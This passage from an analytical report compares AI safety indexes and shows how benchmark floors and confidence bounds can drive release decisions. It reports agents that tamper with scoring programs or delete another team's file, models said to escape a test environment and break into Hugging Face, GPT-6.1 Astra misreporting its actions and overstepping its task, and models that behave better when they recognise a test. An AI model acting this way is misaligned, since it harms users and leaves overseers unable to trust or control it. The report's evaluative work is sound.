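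The leaderboard now covers 81 models, and the audit by Stewart and colleagues found most of its refusal tests saturated. HarmBench still separated the models under the audit's strict pass mark, but AIMS's *HarmBench* entry in the Stanford database lists it as saturated. When models score almost the same on most tests, their ranking can depend largely on BBQ, where accuracy tends to rise with reasoning ability.

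A benchmark's name can also mislead readers about what the composite contains. According to AIMS, HELM's version of HarmBench sends each harmful request to the model directly, whereas the original combines the requests with 16 attack methods and uses a different judge. A high HarmBench score on HELM's leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that a model resists jailbreaks.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

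Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and publishes comparisons, launched its safety index on 1 December 2026 with results for 56 models. The index combines the company's versions of four public evaluations (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench) with its own test of whether refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026).

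Artificial Analysis's score is a weighted mean of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones. It included compliance because a model that refused everything would otherwise come first. It gave refusals more weight because the harms are so serious. The harmless requests concern the same types of harm as the harmful ones, so a model can't do well by avoiding a subject.

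With an ordinary weighted mean, the weight on refusals can determine the ranking. In the invented table, the average refusal rate on plain harmful requests, jailbreaks and biological misuse is 85% for A, 93% for B and 99% for C. The compliance rate on harmless requests is 94% for A, 92% for B and 80% for C.

| Weight on refusals | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 88.6 | 92.6 | 91.4 | B |
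| 75% | 87.3 | 92.8 | 94.3 | C |

B and C swap ranks when the weight on refusals passes two-thirds, so either model could come first in an index described only as "weighted towards refusals". A program that refused everything would score 60 with the first weight and 75 with the second.

Artificial Analysis limited the first version to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right response is a matter of judgment. It also left out data privacy, which depends heavily on context. It plans to add sycophancy, deception and malicious use of tools in later versions.

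Those exclusions make the refusal results easier to defend, but they leave a narrow definition of safety. Artificial Analysis introduces the index by citing recent incidents in which models did harm while persistently pursuing their goals. A model could behave like that as an agent and still score highly, because the index measures only how models respond to requests.

Comparing open-weight and proprietary models also needs care, because Artificial Analysis tests them differently. It tests proprietary models through their developers' services, but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, the separate programs that block dangerous requests or responses. Testing without classifiers reflects what a motivated attacker could do, since anyone who downloads a model can leave the classifier out. But an open-weight model run behind a good classifier may be safer than its score suggests.

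### AILuminate

MLCommons, a non-profit association of companies and academics, developed AILuminate as an industry standard for general-purpose chatbots. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes its 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, indiscriminate weapons, self-harm, privacy and specialised advice. Each test is a single prompt designed to draw out dangerous, illegal or undesirable behaviour. A group of specially trained language models classifies each response as violating the standard or not, and people check a small share of the results.

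MLCommons gives each chatbot one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent, both overall and for each hazard. It intended the overall grade for non-experts and the hazard grades for experts, because a chatbot for schools faces different hazards from one for lawyers. The hazard grades can also reveal a specific weakness, such as one on biological misuse, that a single overall grade could hide.

The grades compare a chatbot with a reference rather than with a fixed standard of acceptable risk. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a good grade indicates low risk, or lower risk than a reference based on accessible models, but not the absence of risk.

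The choice of reference therefore affects the result. On the three invented benchmarks of harmful requests, the average failure rates are 15% for A, 7% for B and 1% for C. B would have fewer than half as many failures as the reference if the reference were A, but seven times as many if it were C. The choice can change whether B looks good, even though B's failure rate is lower than A's either way.

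A relative grade, like a rank, is more useful to a buyer choosing among available products than to a regulator deciding whether any of them is safe enough. A chatbot's grade can also fall when the reference improves, even if the chatbot hasn't changed.

MLCommons describes the uncertainty as substantial and attributes it to the sample of prompts, mistakes by the judges and variation in a chatbot's responses to the same prompt. Broad grades stop readers from attaching meaning to tiny differences in score, but a chatbot near a boundary can still change grade by chance. In Messing's experiment with AILuminate prompts, much of the variance came from how strict the judges were, which suggests that changing the judge could also change such a chatbot's grade.

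MLCommons keeps the official prompts hidden and gives developers a separate practice set, which makes it harder to train on the test. However, the test does not penalize over-refusal. It contains only hazardous prompts and classifies each response as violating or not, so a chatbot that refused everything would look excellent.

### FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI ranks models by how much it estimates an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak", defined as a way past a model's safeguards that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives results for four models, which FAR.AI tested under identical conditions with several hundred thousand prompts about chemical, biological, cyber and similar threats.

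| Model | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | More than $14,000 (none found) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | More than $14,000 (none found) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |

Dollar costs form a ratio scale, so it makes sense to describe the gap between Grok 4.5 and the two strongest models as more than 240-fold. But the figure for those two models, "more than $14,000", is a lower limit, so readers can't use it to determine which of the two is stronger or to calculate a meaningful average cost.

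The $58 figure is for an attack that worked in every domain tested. Grok 4.5's figure for cyber attacks alone was $24, so a ranking by each model's weakest domain would use $24 instead.

The definition also has a sharp threshold. An attack that worked on 74% of requests wouldn't count as universal, so a model with many such weaknesses could get the same result as a model with none. A model that refused everything would be impossible to break, and the measure doesn't penalize over-refusal.

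FAR.AI ranks models from least to most secure because an attacker who fails with one is likely to try another. It also publishes the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of attacks that a model should withstand. FAR.AI based the standard entirely on defences that developers already use, so no company can object that it is technically infeasible.

Meeting the standard doesn't certify a model as secure. The dollar figures are for a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own tools, and for some models expert knowledge increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI calls its estimates optimistic for that reason.

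### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan organises its tracker by benchmark, model and risk area, and the front page gives no overall score. Its researchers write the benchmarks, keep the items private to keep them out of training data, and publish every result. For the misuse benchmarks below, each figure is the chance that an attack succeeds on the first attempt. Lower figures are better in every column.

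| Model | Chemical misuse (%) | Biological misuse (%) | Cheating by agents (%) | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4 | 2.9 | 0.8 | 16 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7 | 6.2 | 8.0 | 8 |

A simple rule is enough to combine these three columns because they all rank the models in the same order. Extending the comparison is harder because Astra has twice as many published results as Neon, and the misuse benchmarks cover 54 models while the cheating benchmark covers 20. Averaging all the results for each model would compare models on different sets of tests.

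Each benchmark's rate is already an average, so even reporting the benchmarks separately involves some aggregation. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the cheating benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the task and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The average counts runs in which an agent cheated, however serious or trivial the consequences.

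### The Future of Life Institute's grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) judges how responsibly nine companies develop and release AI. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer edition, its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts graded the companies, though not every expert graded every domain.

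The evidence includes company policies, protection for whistleblowers, safety research and military contracts. Only four of the 37 indicators come from safety benchmarks, and one of those four is HELM Safety. If the experts weighted all nine indicators in the Current Harms domain equally, the four would make up about 7% of a company's overall score, and HELM Safety less than 2%.

The institute converts letter grades into numbers on the scale American universities use, where A+ is 4.3, C is 2.0 and F is 0. It averages the experts' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores.

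| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
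| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

Letter grades show only order, so averaging them requires an assumption about how far apart they are. On this scale, rising from F to D− adds 0.7 points, but rising from D− to D adds only 0.3. A company with a D− and a C− would therefore average 1.2, while one with an F and a C+ would average 1.15. If every step were worth the same, the second company would score higher.

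Averaging also assumes that experts mean the same thing by a C, and that a better grade in one domain can make up for a worse one in another. An unusually strict expert who graded every company in a domain would lower all their scores but might not change the companies' ranking. The low grades for existential safety could therefore be partly due to which experts graded that domain, although the institute and its panel attribute them to weak plans for controlling future systems.

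Converting the averages back into letters hides further differences. OpenAI has fallen from C+ to C since the previous edition, but its score is only 0.02 below the C+ boundary. Google DeepMind also gets a C, with a score 0.27 lower than OpenAI's.

Rounding scores to letter grades reverses the order of one pair of companies. Alibaba Cloud's letters match Z.ai's in five domains and are better in the sixth, governance, but Z.ai ranks higher, 0.88 to 0.87. Averaging the published letters puts Alibaba Cloud ahead, 0.68 to 0.57. An F covers every score below 0.7, so two companies with the same F can have very different scores.

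Combining domains matters more for Meta. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both beat it by a full letter grade in Current Harms, the domain that contains the safety benchmarks, but Meta ranks above them overall because it did better on risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing. Someone choosing between these companies' models has good reason to look at the Current Harms grades first.

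Missing information could also affect the ranking. The five companies that returned the institute's survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) rank above the four that didn't. Responsible companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives the experts more evidence, and returning the survey is one of the indicators. The institute acknowledges that poor transparency can be hard to distinguish from poor practice.

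The institute set no fixed weights within domains because it wanted the experts to emphasise what they considered most important. It recognises that this discretion makes grading less consistent. It also keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores 12 companies' published plans for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria with set weights. Anthropic's plan scored highest at 34%, the median was 18%, and Cohere's scored lowest at 8%. The Future of Life Institute's experts also put Anthropic first for its framework, but gave it a B−, which would leave a reader with a much better impression of the plan than 34% would. The two assessments use the same four broad headings, though they were made months apart.

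### The six indexes compared

| Index | Inputs | Scale | Rule | Weights | Over-refusal | Uncertainty | Missing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | Five benchmarks | 0 to 1 | Mean | Equal | Part of one benchmark | Not included in the mean | Stanford runs every test |
| Artificial Analysis | Five evaluations | Percentages | Weighted mean | More on refusals | Lowers the score | Not included in the mean | Artificial Analysis runs the tests |
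| AILuminate | Prompts on 12 hazards | Five grades | Comparison with a reference | Separate grades for each hazard | No penalty | Described as substantial | MLCommons uses one hidden set of prompts |
| Gray Swan | 17 benchmarks | Mostly failure rates | None across benchmarks | None across benchmarks | Left to the reader | Repeated runs in the cheating test | Coverage differs between models |
| FAR.AI | Attacks in several domains | Dollars | Cost of a universal jailbreak, plus a floor | None | No penalty | Lower limit if no jailbreak is found | Four models at launch |
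| Future of Life Institute | 37 indicators | 0 to 4.3, and letters | Mean of experts' grades, then of domains | Equal for domains, discretionary within them | Affects some of the benchmarks used | Individual grades confidential | Experts rely on public evidence |

These indexes differ most clearly in how they treat over-refusal. A program that refuses everything would do perfectly on FAR.AI's and AILuminate's measures and get a middling score on HELM Safety. Its score under the Artificial Analysis rule would depend on the weight given to refusals.

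### Whether their orders agree

The indexes are hard to compare because they often test different models, or different versions from the same developer. Four developers appear in three of the indexes. The cheating rates for GPT-6.2 Astra and the Gemini 4 models come from Gray Swan's page, and the others come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

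| Developer | Future of Life Institute score | FAR.AI cost | Gray Swan cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | More than $14,000 (Claude Fable 5) | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | More than $14,000 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Less than $300 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | 0.65 | $58 (Grok 4.5) | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

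The Future of Life Institute and FAR.AI agree on the order of five of the six possible pairs among the four developers. FAR.AI's results leave the sixth pair, Anthropic and OpenAI, undecided. The institute's order also matches the cheating rates for five pairs if Gemini 4 Neon represents Google, with only Anthropic and OpenAI reversed. If Gemini 3.8 Flash represents Google instead, xAI moves ahead of Google and the agreement falls to four pairs, even though the test and the rule stay the same.

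The agreement is encouraging because the inputs are so different, but four developers are too few to establish a general pattern. A company with a large safety team may both publish better policies and build stronger safeguards. Agreement between the institute's index and HELM Safety would be even weaker evidence, because the experts see HELM Safety's results before grading.

Models sometimes change order, or stop being tied, from one benchmark to another because the tests differ. Gray Swan gives Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 the same cheating rate, 4.1%. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5 on another cheating benchmark. Both benchmarks average results over a set of situations, so the difference probably comes from the situations and the judges rather than from how the results are combined.

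In that second benchmark, most of Fable 5.2's cheating occurred in two environments, so its average depends heavily on whether the benchmark includes them. Prompt wording also mattered. In one environment, adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these findings tentative because they come from a couple of days' work. If they hold up, a small change to the prompt could affect the gap between two models more than most changes to the aggregation rule would.

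## Turning the results into a deployment decision

A company could require a minimum average score before it releases any of the three invented models. If the minimum is 90, all three qualify, including A, which failed to refuse 80 of 200 requests for help with biological misuse. The company could instead set a floor for each benchmark, meaning a minimum score that results on other benchmarks can't make up for. With floors of 90 on biological misuse and 85 on each of the other seven benchmarks, only B qualifies.

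| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of at least 90 | Passes (90.0) | Passes (91.0) | Passes (91.75) |
| Mean of at least 91.5 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Floors of 85, and 90 on biological misuse | Fails (60 on biological misuse) | Passes | Fails (80 on harmless requests) |

### When a strength may offset a weakness

Requiring a minimum mean score lets a good result on one benchmark make up for a bad one on another. This is defensible when the failures do similar, limited harm to the same people. Someone choosing a writing assistant might accept a few more false answers in return for less flattery. Both failures affect that person, who can check the answers and switch to another product.

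Offsetting is much harder to defend when the harm is severe or irreversible, or when it falls on people who get none of the benefits. The victims of a biological attack would gain nothing from A's good results on sycophancy. A floor also makes sense when one kind of failure undermines the other evidence. If an agent tampers with the programs that score its work, its other scores may be wrong too.

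Floors have drawbacks too. A model that passes 180 of 200 biological items meets a floor of 90% and one that passes 179 doesn't, although the difference in risk is tiny. A model also gets no credit for exceeding a floor. Model C would let through 4 of the 200 biological requests and Model B would let through 18, but C fails because it refused 40 harmless requests when the floor allowed 30. An evaluator who fears biological attacks more than over-refusal might reasonably object that the rule has rejected the wrong model. Putting a floor on every benchmark makes every shortfall disqualifying, so it is better to reserve floors for failures serious enough to rule out a model on their own.

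A mixed rule applies floors first and then compares the models that pass. Suppose the company lowers the floor on harmless requests to 80. B and C both pass, and C has the better mean. Because the floors have excluded A, the company can let high scores make up for lower ones without accepting a dangerous weakness because the average is good.

Adding or removing a competitor can't change which models meet a fixed floor, but it can still affect the comparison that follows. In the full table, C leads B by 8 points to 5 under the Borda count. Once A is excluded for failing to meet the floors, B and C tie at 4 points each. Comparing the models by their mean scores avoids this problem.

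### Where a floor comes from

A floor should reflect how much harm is tolerable, and current models' scores are little help in deciding that. Yu and colleagues explain that safety engineers express acceptable risk as a target probability of dangerous failure. An evaluator can work backwards from such a target to a benchmark score.

Suppose people send a service 10,000 requests for help with biological misuse each year. A separate filter catches 95% of the harmful answers, and the company will tolerate at most 50 reaching users. The model can then fail on up to 10% of the requests, because 10,000 × 10% × 5% = 50, so the floor is 90. If the filter caught only 80% of harmful answers, the floor would be 97.5.

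This calculation assumes that the filter is equally likely to catch any harmful answer. A disguised request that gets past the model may also get past the filter, in which case the floor should be higher. The limit of 50 is a value judgment, and the number of requests is a guess until the service is in use. Writing down the calculation at least lets other people dispute a particular number in it, instead of an unexplained 90.

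### Showing that a model meets its floors

B's score of 91 on biological misuse is above the floor, but it comes from only 200 items. A one-sided lower bound gives a cautious estimate of the true pass rate:

lower bound = p − 1.645 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the measured pass rate and n is the number of independent items. About 95% of such bounds fall below the true rate. B's bound is 87.7%, so the test doesn't show that B meets a floor of 90. More exact methods give a slightly lower bound.

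At the same pass rate, about 2,200 items would be enough to raise the bound to 90%. But a model with a true rate of exactly 91% would score below 91% in about half of such tests, which would leave the bound below 90%. The developer would need roughly 5,000 items to have an 80% chance of getting a bound of at least 90%.

B has the same problem on truthful answers, where its score is 88 and its lower bound is 84.2. With about 320 items at the same pass rate, the lower bound would reach the floor of 85. B's lower bounds on the other six benchmarks are above their floors. If the company requires every lower bound to reach its floor, none of the three models qualifies.

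Perfect scores also leave some doubt. When a model passes all n items, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. C's 200 passes on plain harmful requests therefore show only that its failure rate is probably below 1.5%. To show that a model fails less than once in 1,000 requests, an evaluator would need about 3,000 items with no failures.

These bounds cover only the error from having a limited number of test items. They don't account for a lenient judge, or for a model that recognises the test and behaves better than it would in use.

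### Who should bear the doubt

When the result is uncertain, a company can require proof that the model meets the floor, compare only the reported score with the floor, or reject the model only if the test shows that it misses the floor. The following table applies these rules to a floor of 90 and a 200-item test. The last three columns give the chance that a model passes, depending on its true pass rate.

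| Rule | Passes needed | True rate 89% | True rate 91% | True rate 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound must reach 90% | 186 | 4% | 20% | 92% |
| Reported score must reach 90% | 180 | 38% | 74% | Almost 100% |
| Upper bound must reach 90% | 172 | 92% | 99% | Almost 100% |

Under the strictest rule, a model with a true rate of 91%, which meets the floor, would fail four times out of five. Under the most lenient rule, a model with a true rate of 89%, which misses the floor, would nearly always pass. Choosing between the rules means deciding whether it is worse to fail a model that meets the floor or to pass one that misses it.

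The lenient rule also gives developers a reason to test less. A model that passes 16 of 20 items has an upper bound of 94.7%, so it would qualify. If it passed 160 of 200, its upper bound would be 84.7% and it would fail. The strict rule gives developers a reason to test more, because a good model is more likely to qualify when it is tested on more items.

There is a strong argument for counting uncertainty about severe harms against developers, because they profit from the release and can pay for more testing, while the people at risk usually can't do either. The argument is weaker for sycophancy or over-refusal, where a wrong decision does less harm and delaying a useful product also has drawbacks. A company could require the lower bound to reach the floor on biological misuse and use reported scores for everything else. B would then fail only on biological misuse, so the developer would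 know which test to extend.

Strict rules can be expensive, though. Experts may have to write and check thousands of biology test items, which a small developer might not be able to afford. A regulator could reduce this cost by running a shared test, as Stanford did with HELM Safety.

The company has to count every attempt, whatever rule it uses. A model with a true rate of 89% has a 38% chance of reaching a reported score of 90. If its developer could take three tests with fresh items and submit the best result, the chance would rise to about 76%. The company can prevent this by deciding in advance how many attempts to allow and combining their results.

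### Many floors at once

Each additional floor gives an acceptable model another opportunity to fail by bad luck. If the chance is 2% on each of eight independent floors, the chance of failing at least one is

1 − 0.98⁸ = 15%.

With 50 floors, the total chance would be 64%. To keep it at 5% with eight floors, the chance on each floor would have to be about 0.6%.

The true chance of blocking a safe model is lower if the same models tend to fail the same benchmarks, as they may on two similar refusal tests. An evaluator could lower every benchmark's minimum score slightly to block fewer safe models, but that would let more unsafe ones through. Testing more items reduces both kinds of mistake, and so does dropping the minimum score on benchmarks where a failure wouldn't justify blocking the release.

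### How developers and regulators decide

Developers' published frameworks mostly concern severe risks. Their thresholds are often levels of dangerous capability, so a high score on a test of those capabilities counts against the model. A developer can usually still release a model that reaches a threshold if it adds protections and then judges the remaining risk acceptable.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It sets three tiers each for cyber attacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches the second weapons tier if it can give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. It reaches the third if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat,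 or complete the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human help. OpenAI has no settled tiers for harmful manipulation, and considers monitoring after release a better protection against it than tests before release.

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and compares the results with performance levels it chose in advance. The final decision about a tier is a "holistic judgment" that also draws on outside experts, attempts by people to break the safeguards, and the quality of the tests. The company then judges whether the risk that remains after its protections is acceptable. If it isn't, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further protections. The process doesn't combine the four risks into one score, so a low cyber risk can't offset a high biological one.

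OpenAI has sometimes treated models as having crossed a capability threshold because it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports, for example, that in August OpenAI could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had "critical" cyber capabilities, so it expanded testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

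These rules are changing quickly. OpenAI (2026) published the governance framework in May to explain how its practices fit new laws, and described its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. By August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In the breach, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks and tightened its alignment thresholds. A model that passed under the old thresholds might therefore fail under the new ones with the same scores.

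OpenAI also introduced an alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra that could block even internal use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company's long-term goal is a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI acknowledges that it will be difficult to make safety cases as rigorous for AI.

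Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 with extra protections against weapons misuse. It had separate thresholds for help with known weapons and with novel ones, but it had to use judgment to decide whether the evidence reached either one. It based its conclusions on evidence about weapons, and good results on honesty or over-refusal couldn't offset that evidence.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework sets thresholds called "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra protections. The company uses tests for early warning that a model is approaching a level. If a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model. Each level concerns a particular danger, and the framework doesn't average them.

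In the European Union, the AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission uses its judgment to decide that the model has an equivalent impact. The law presumes that a model meets the first condition if the computation used to train it exceeded a numerical threshold.

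A voluntary Code of Practice describes how developers can meet these duties. Developers that follow the final text, published in July 2025, define measurable tiers of risk, explain how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin. The code doesn't require a composite score. Developers choose their own tiers, so two companies can follow the code and set different floors.

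*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), an outside study for the European Commission's research centre, proposes making more use of safety benchmarks, alongside capability tests, to decide which models get extra duties, because a less capable model can still have dangerous tendencies. Only models that reach a capability threshold, or that developers intend for high-risk uses, would need the most expensive safety tests. Vanschoren warns that classifying too many models as risky could burden small companies, while classifying too few could leave serious dangers unaddressed. The proposal does not represent the Commission's position.

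| | What is a threshold | What is left to judgment | Composite score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Risk tiers, and test results chosen in advance | Whether a model has reached a tier, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable | None across risks |
| Anthropic, for Opus 5 and weapons | Two levels of help with weapons | Whether the evidence shows that the model has reached them | None |
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels | Whether the safety case is good enough | None across levels |
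| EU Code of Practice | Tiers defined by each developer | Whether the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin | Not required |

All four set a separate threshold for each danger. Trade-offs between strengths and weaknesses come later and are less visible, when people judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For example, someone might decide that strong monitoring makes up for weak refusals, without stating how much monitoring is enough. Outsiders can check that judgment only if the developer publishes its reasons.

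### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without human help. However, it did worse than its predecessor in two areas, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026, *Wall Street Journal*).

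GPT-6.1 Astra had problems with deception and with what OpenAI calls scope authorization, meaning whether an agent stays within the task that the user approved. The model wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It would also continue without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The *Journal* didn't identify the two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). The system card for the earlier GPT-6 Astra has separate results on deceiving users and obeying restrictions, but nobody outside the company can tell whether OpenAI used the same tests to decide on GPT-6.1. Without the scores, outsiders also can't tell how large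 the declines were or whether they could have been due to chance.

OpenAI's decision not to release the model looks like the use of a floor, because gains in capability did not change the outcome. But it also fits an offsetting rule under which the gains were too small to make up for the losses. Kobie (2026) reported in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that Jain described looking for the right balance between an agent that stays within its task and one that isn't lazy when it meets an obstacle. OpenAI may have used that trade-off to choose a minimum standard and then applied the standard as a floor.

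Comparing a new model with its predecessor sets a standard that changes with each release. A small decline from a very good model may be harmless, while an improvement on a dangerous one may not be enough. A strict ban on declines is also unworkable because scores vary by chance. If a new model is exactly as safe as the old one on eight independent benchmarks and ties are rare, it has about a 50% chance of scoring lower on each and a more than 99% chance of scoring lower on at least one. A rule against declines therefore needs a margin, such as blocking a release only if the evidence shows a loss of more than 2 points.

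To judge whether OpenAI made the right decision, outsiders would need to know the tests, the scores, the passing threshold and when the company set it. OpenAI had already strengthened its thresholds that summer, so GPT-6.1 Astra might have passed under the earlier rules. In the week before the announcement, the company also paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions.

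### When a panel contradicts itself

Companies and regulators often ask several experts to make the final judgment. Even if the experts agree on a rule for making that judgment, their majority votes can contradict the rule.

Suppose three experts review model B. They agree that the company should release it only if it meets the floors on both biological misuse and truthful answers, the two benchmarks with the weakest evidence, but they disagree about whether that evidence is good enough.

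| | Biological floor met? | Truthfulness floor met? | Release B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Expert 3 | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each expert's judgments are consistent, but the panel finds by 2 to 1 that B meets each floor and also votes 2 to 1 against releasing it. The panel can't explain its rejection by naming a floor that B missed, because for each floor a majority thinks B met it.

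More floors make the conflict worse. Suppose eight experts each think that a model misses only one of eight floors, and each picks a different floor. The panel then votes 7 to 1 on each floor that the model meets it, yet all eight experts vote to reject the model.

Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox because it can happen when several judges decide a case. In 2002, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that changing the voting rule can't remove every problem of this kind, because no rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions for every possible set of opinions. Their result is similar to Arrow's theorem.

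A panel can avoid contradicting itself by choosing what to vote on. If it votes on each floor and then applies the agreed rule, the company releases B and can give reasons, but two of the three experts think the decision is wrong. If it votes only on the release, the verdict reflects the majority's view, but the panel has no agreed explanation, so the developer wouldn't know whether to work on biological misuse or truthfulness.

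Another solution is to require more than a simple majority on each floor. With two floors, the panel could count a floor as met only if more than three-quarters of the experts agree that it is. Fewer than a quarter can then disagree about each floor, so more than half must agree that the model meets both. With eight floors, the same guarantee requires agreement from more than 15/16 of the experts on each floor, which for most panels means all of them. Because a minority of experts can block a developer's release, this rule suits severe risks better than minor ones.

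The panel has to choose its voting procedure before it sees the results. Otherwise, whoever runs the meeting can decide the outcome by choosing which question to put to a vote. Recording each expert's answer on each minimum requirement lets readers see whether the votes conflict.

### A reporting template

A short report can give readers what they need to check a deployment decision. It should name the risks that nobody tested, since Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of 210 safety benchmarks explicitly described such gaps. It should also include evidence from outside the benchmarks. For example, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

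The reasons given for a deployment decision should include the conditions that would reopen it. OpenAI's governance framework requires the company to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. These could include a weaker filter or a new kind of user.

The following example applies the template to model B. It assumes that the company plans to release B publicly and requires proof that B meets the biological floor, but accepts reported scores on the other benchmarks.

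| Part | What to report | Example for model B |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The decision, the product and its users | Whether to release B as a public chatbot with access to tools |
| Full profile | Every score, the number of items, the judge, any missing results and untested risks | Scores of 97, 91, 91, 90, 88, 89, 90 and 92, in the original order, with 200 items each; no test of cyber attacks |
| Floors | Each floor, the reason for it and when the company set it | 90 on biological misuse, from an estimate of tolerable harm, and 85 elsewhere; all set before testing |
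| Intervals | The bounds at each floor, and who bears the doubt | Lower bound of 87.7 on biological misuse, where the developer bears the doubt, so B has not shown that it meets the floor |
| Stability check | Which reasonable changes would reverse the verdict | B would pass if its reported biological score were enough, but three more failures there would put even that score below 90 |
| Reasons | The verdict, who made it, other evidence, any dissent and what would reopen the decision | Do not release yet; test B on several thousand new biological items and reconsider if the lower bound from all the results reaches 90 |
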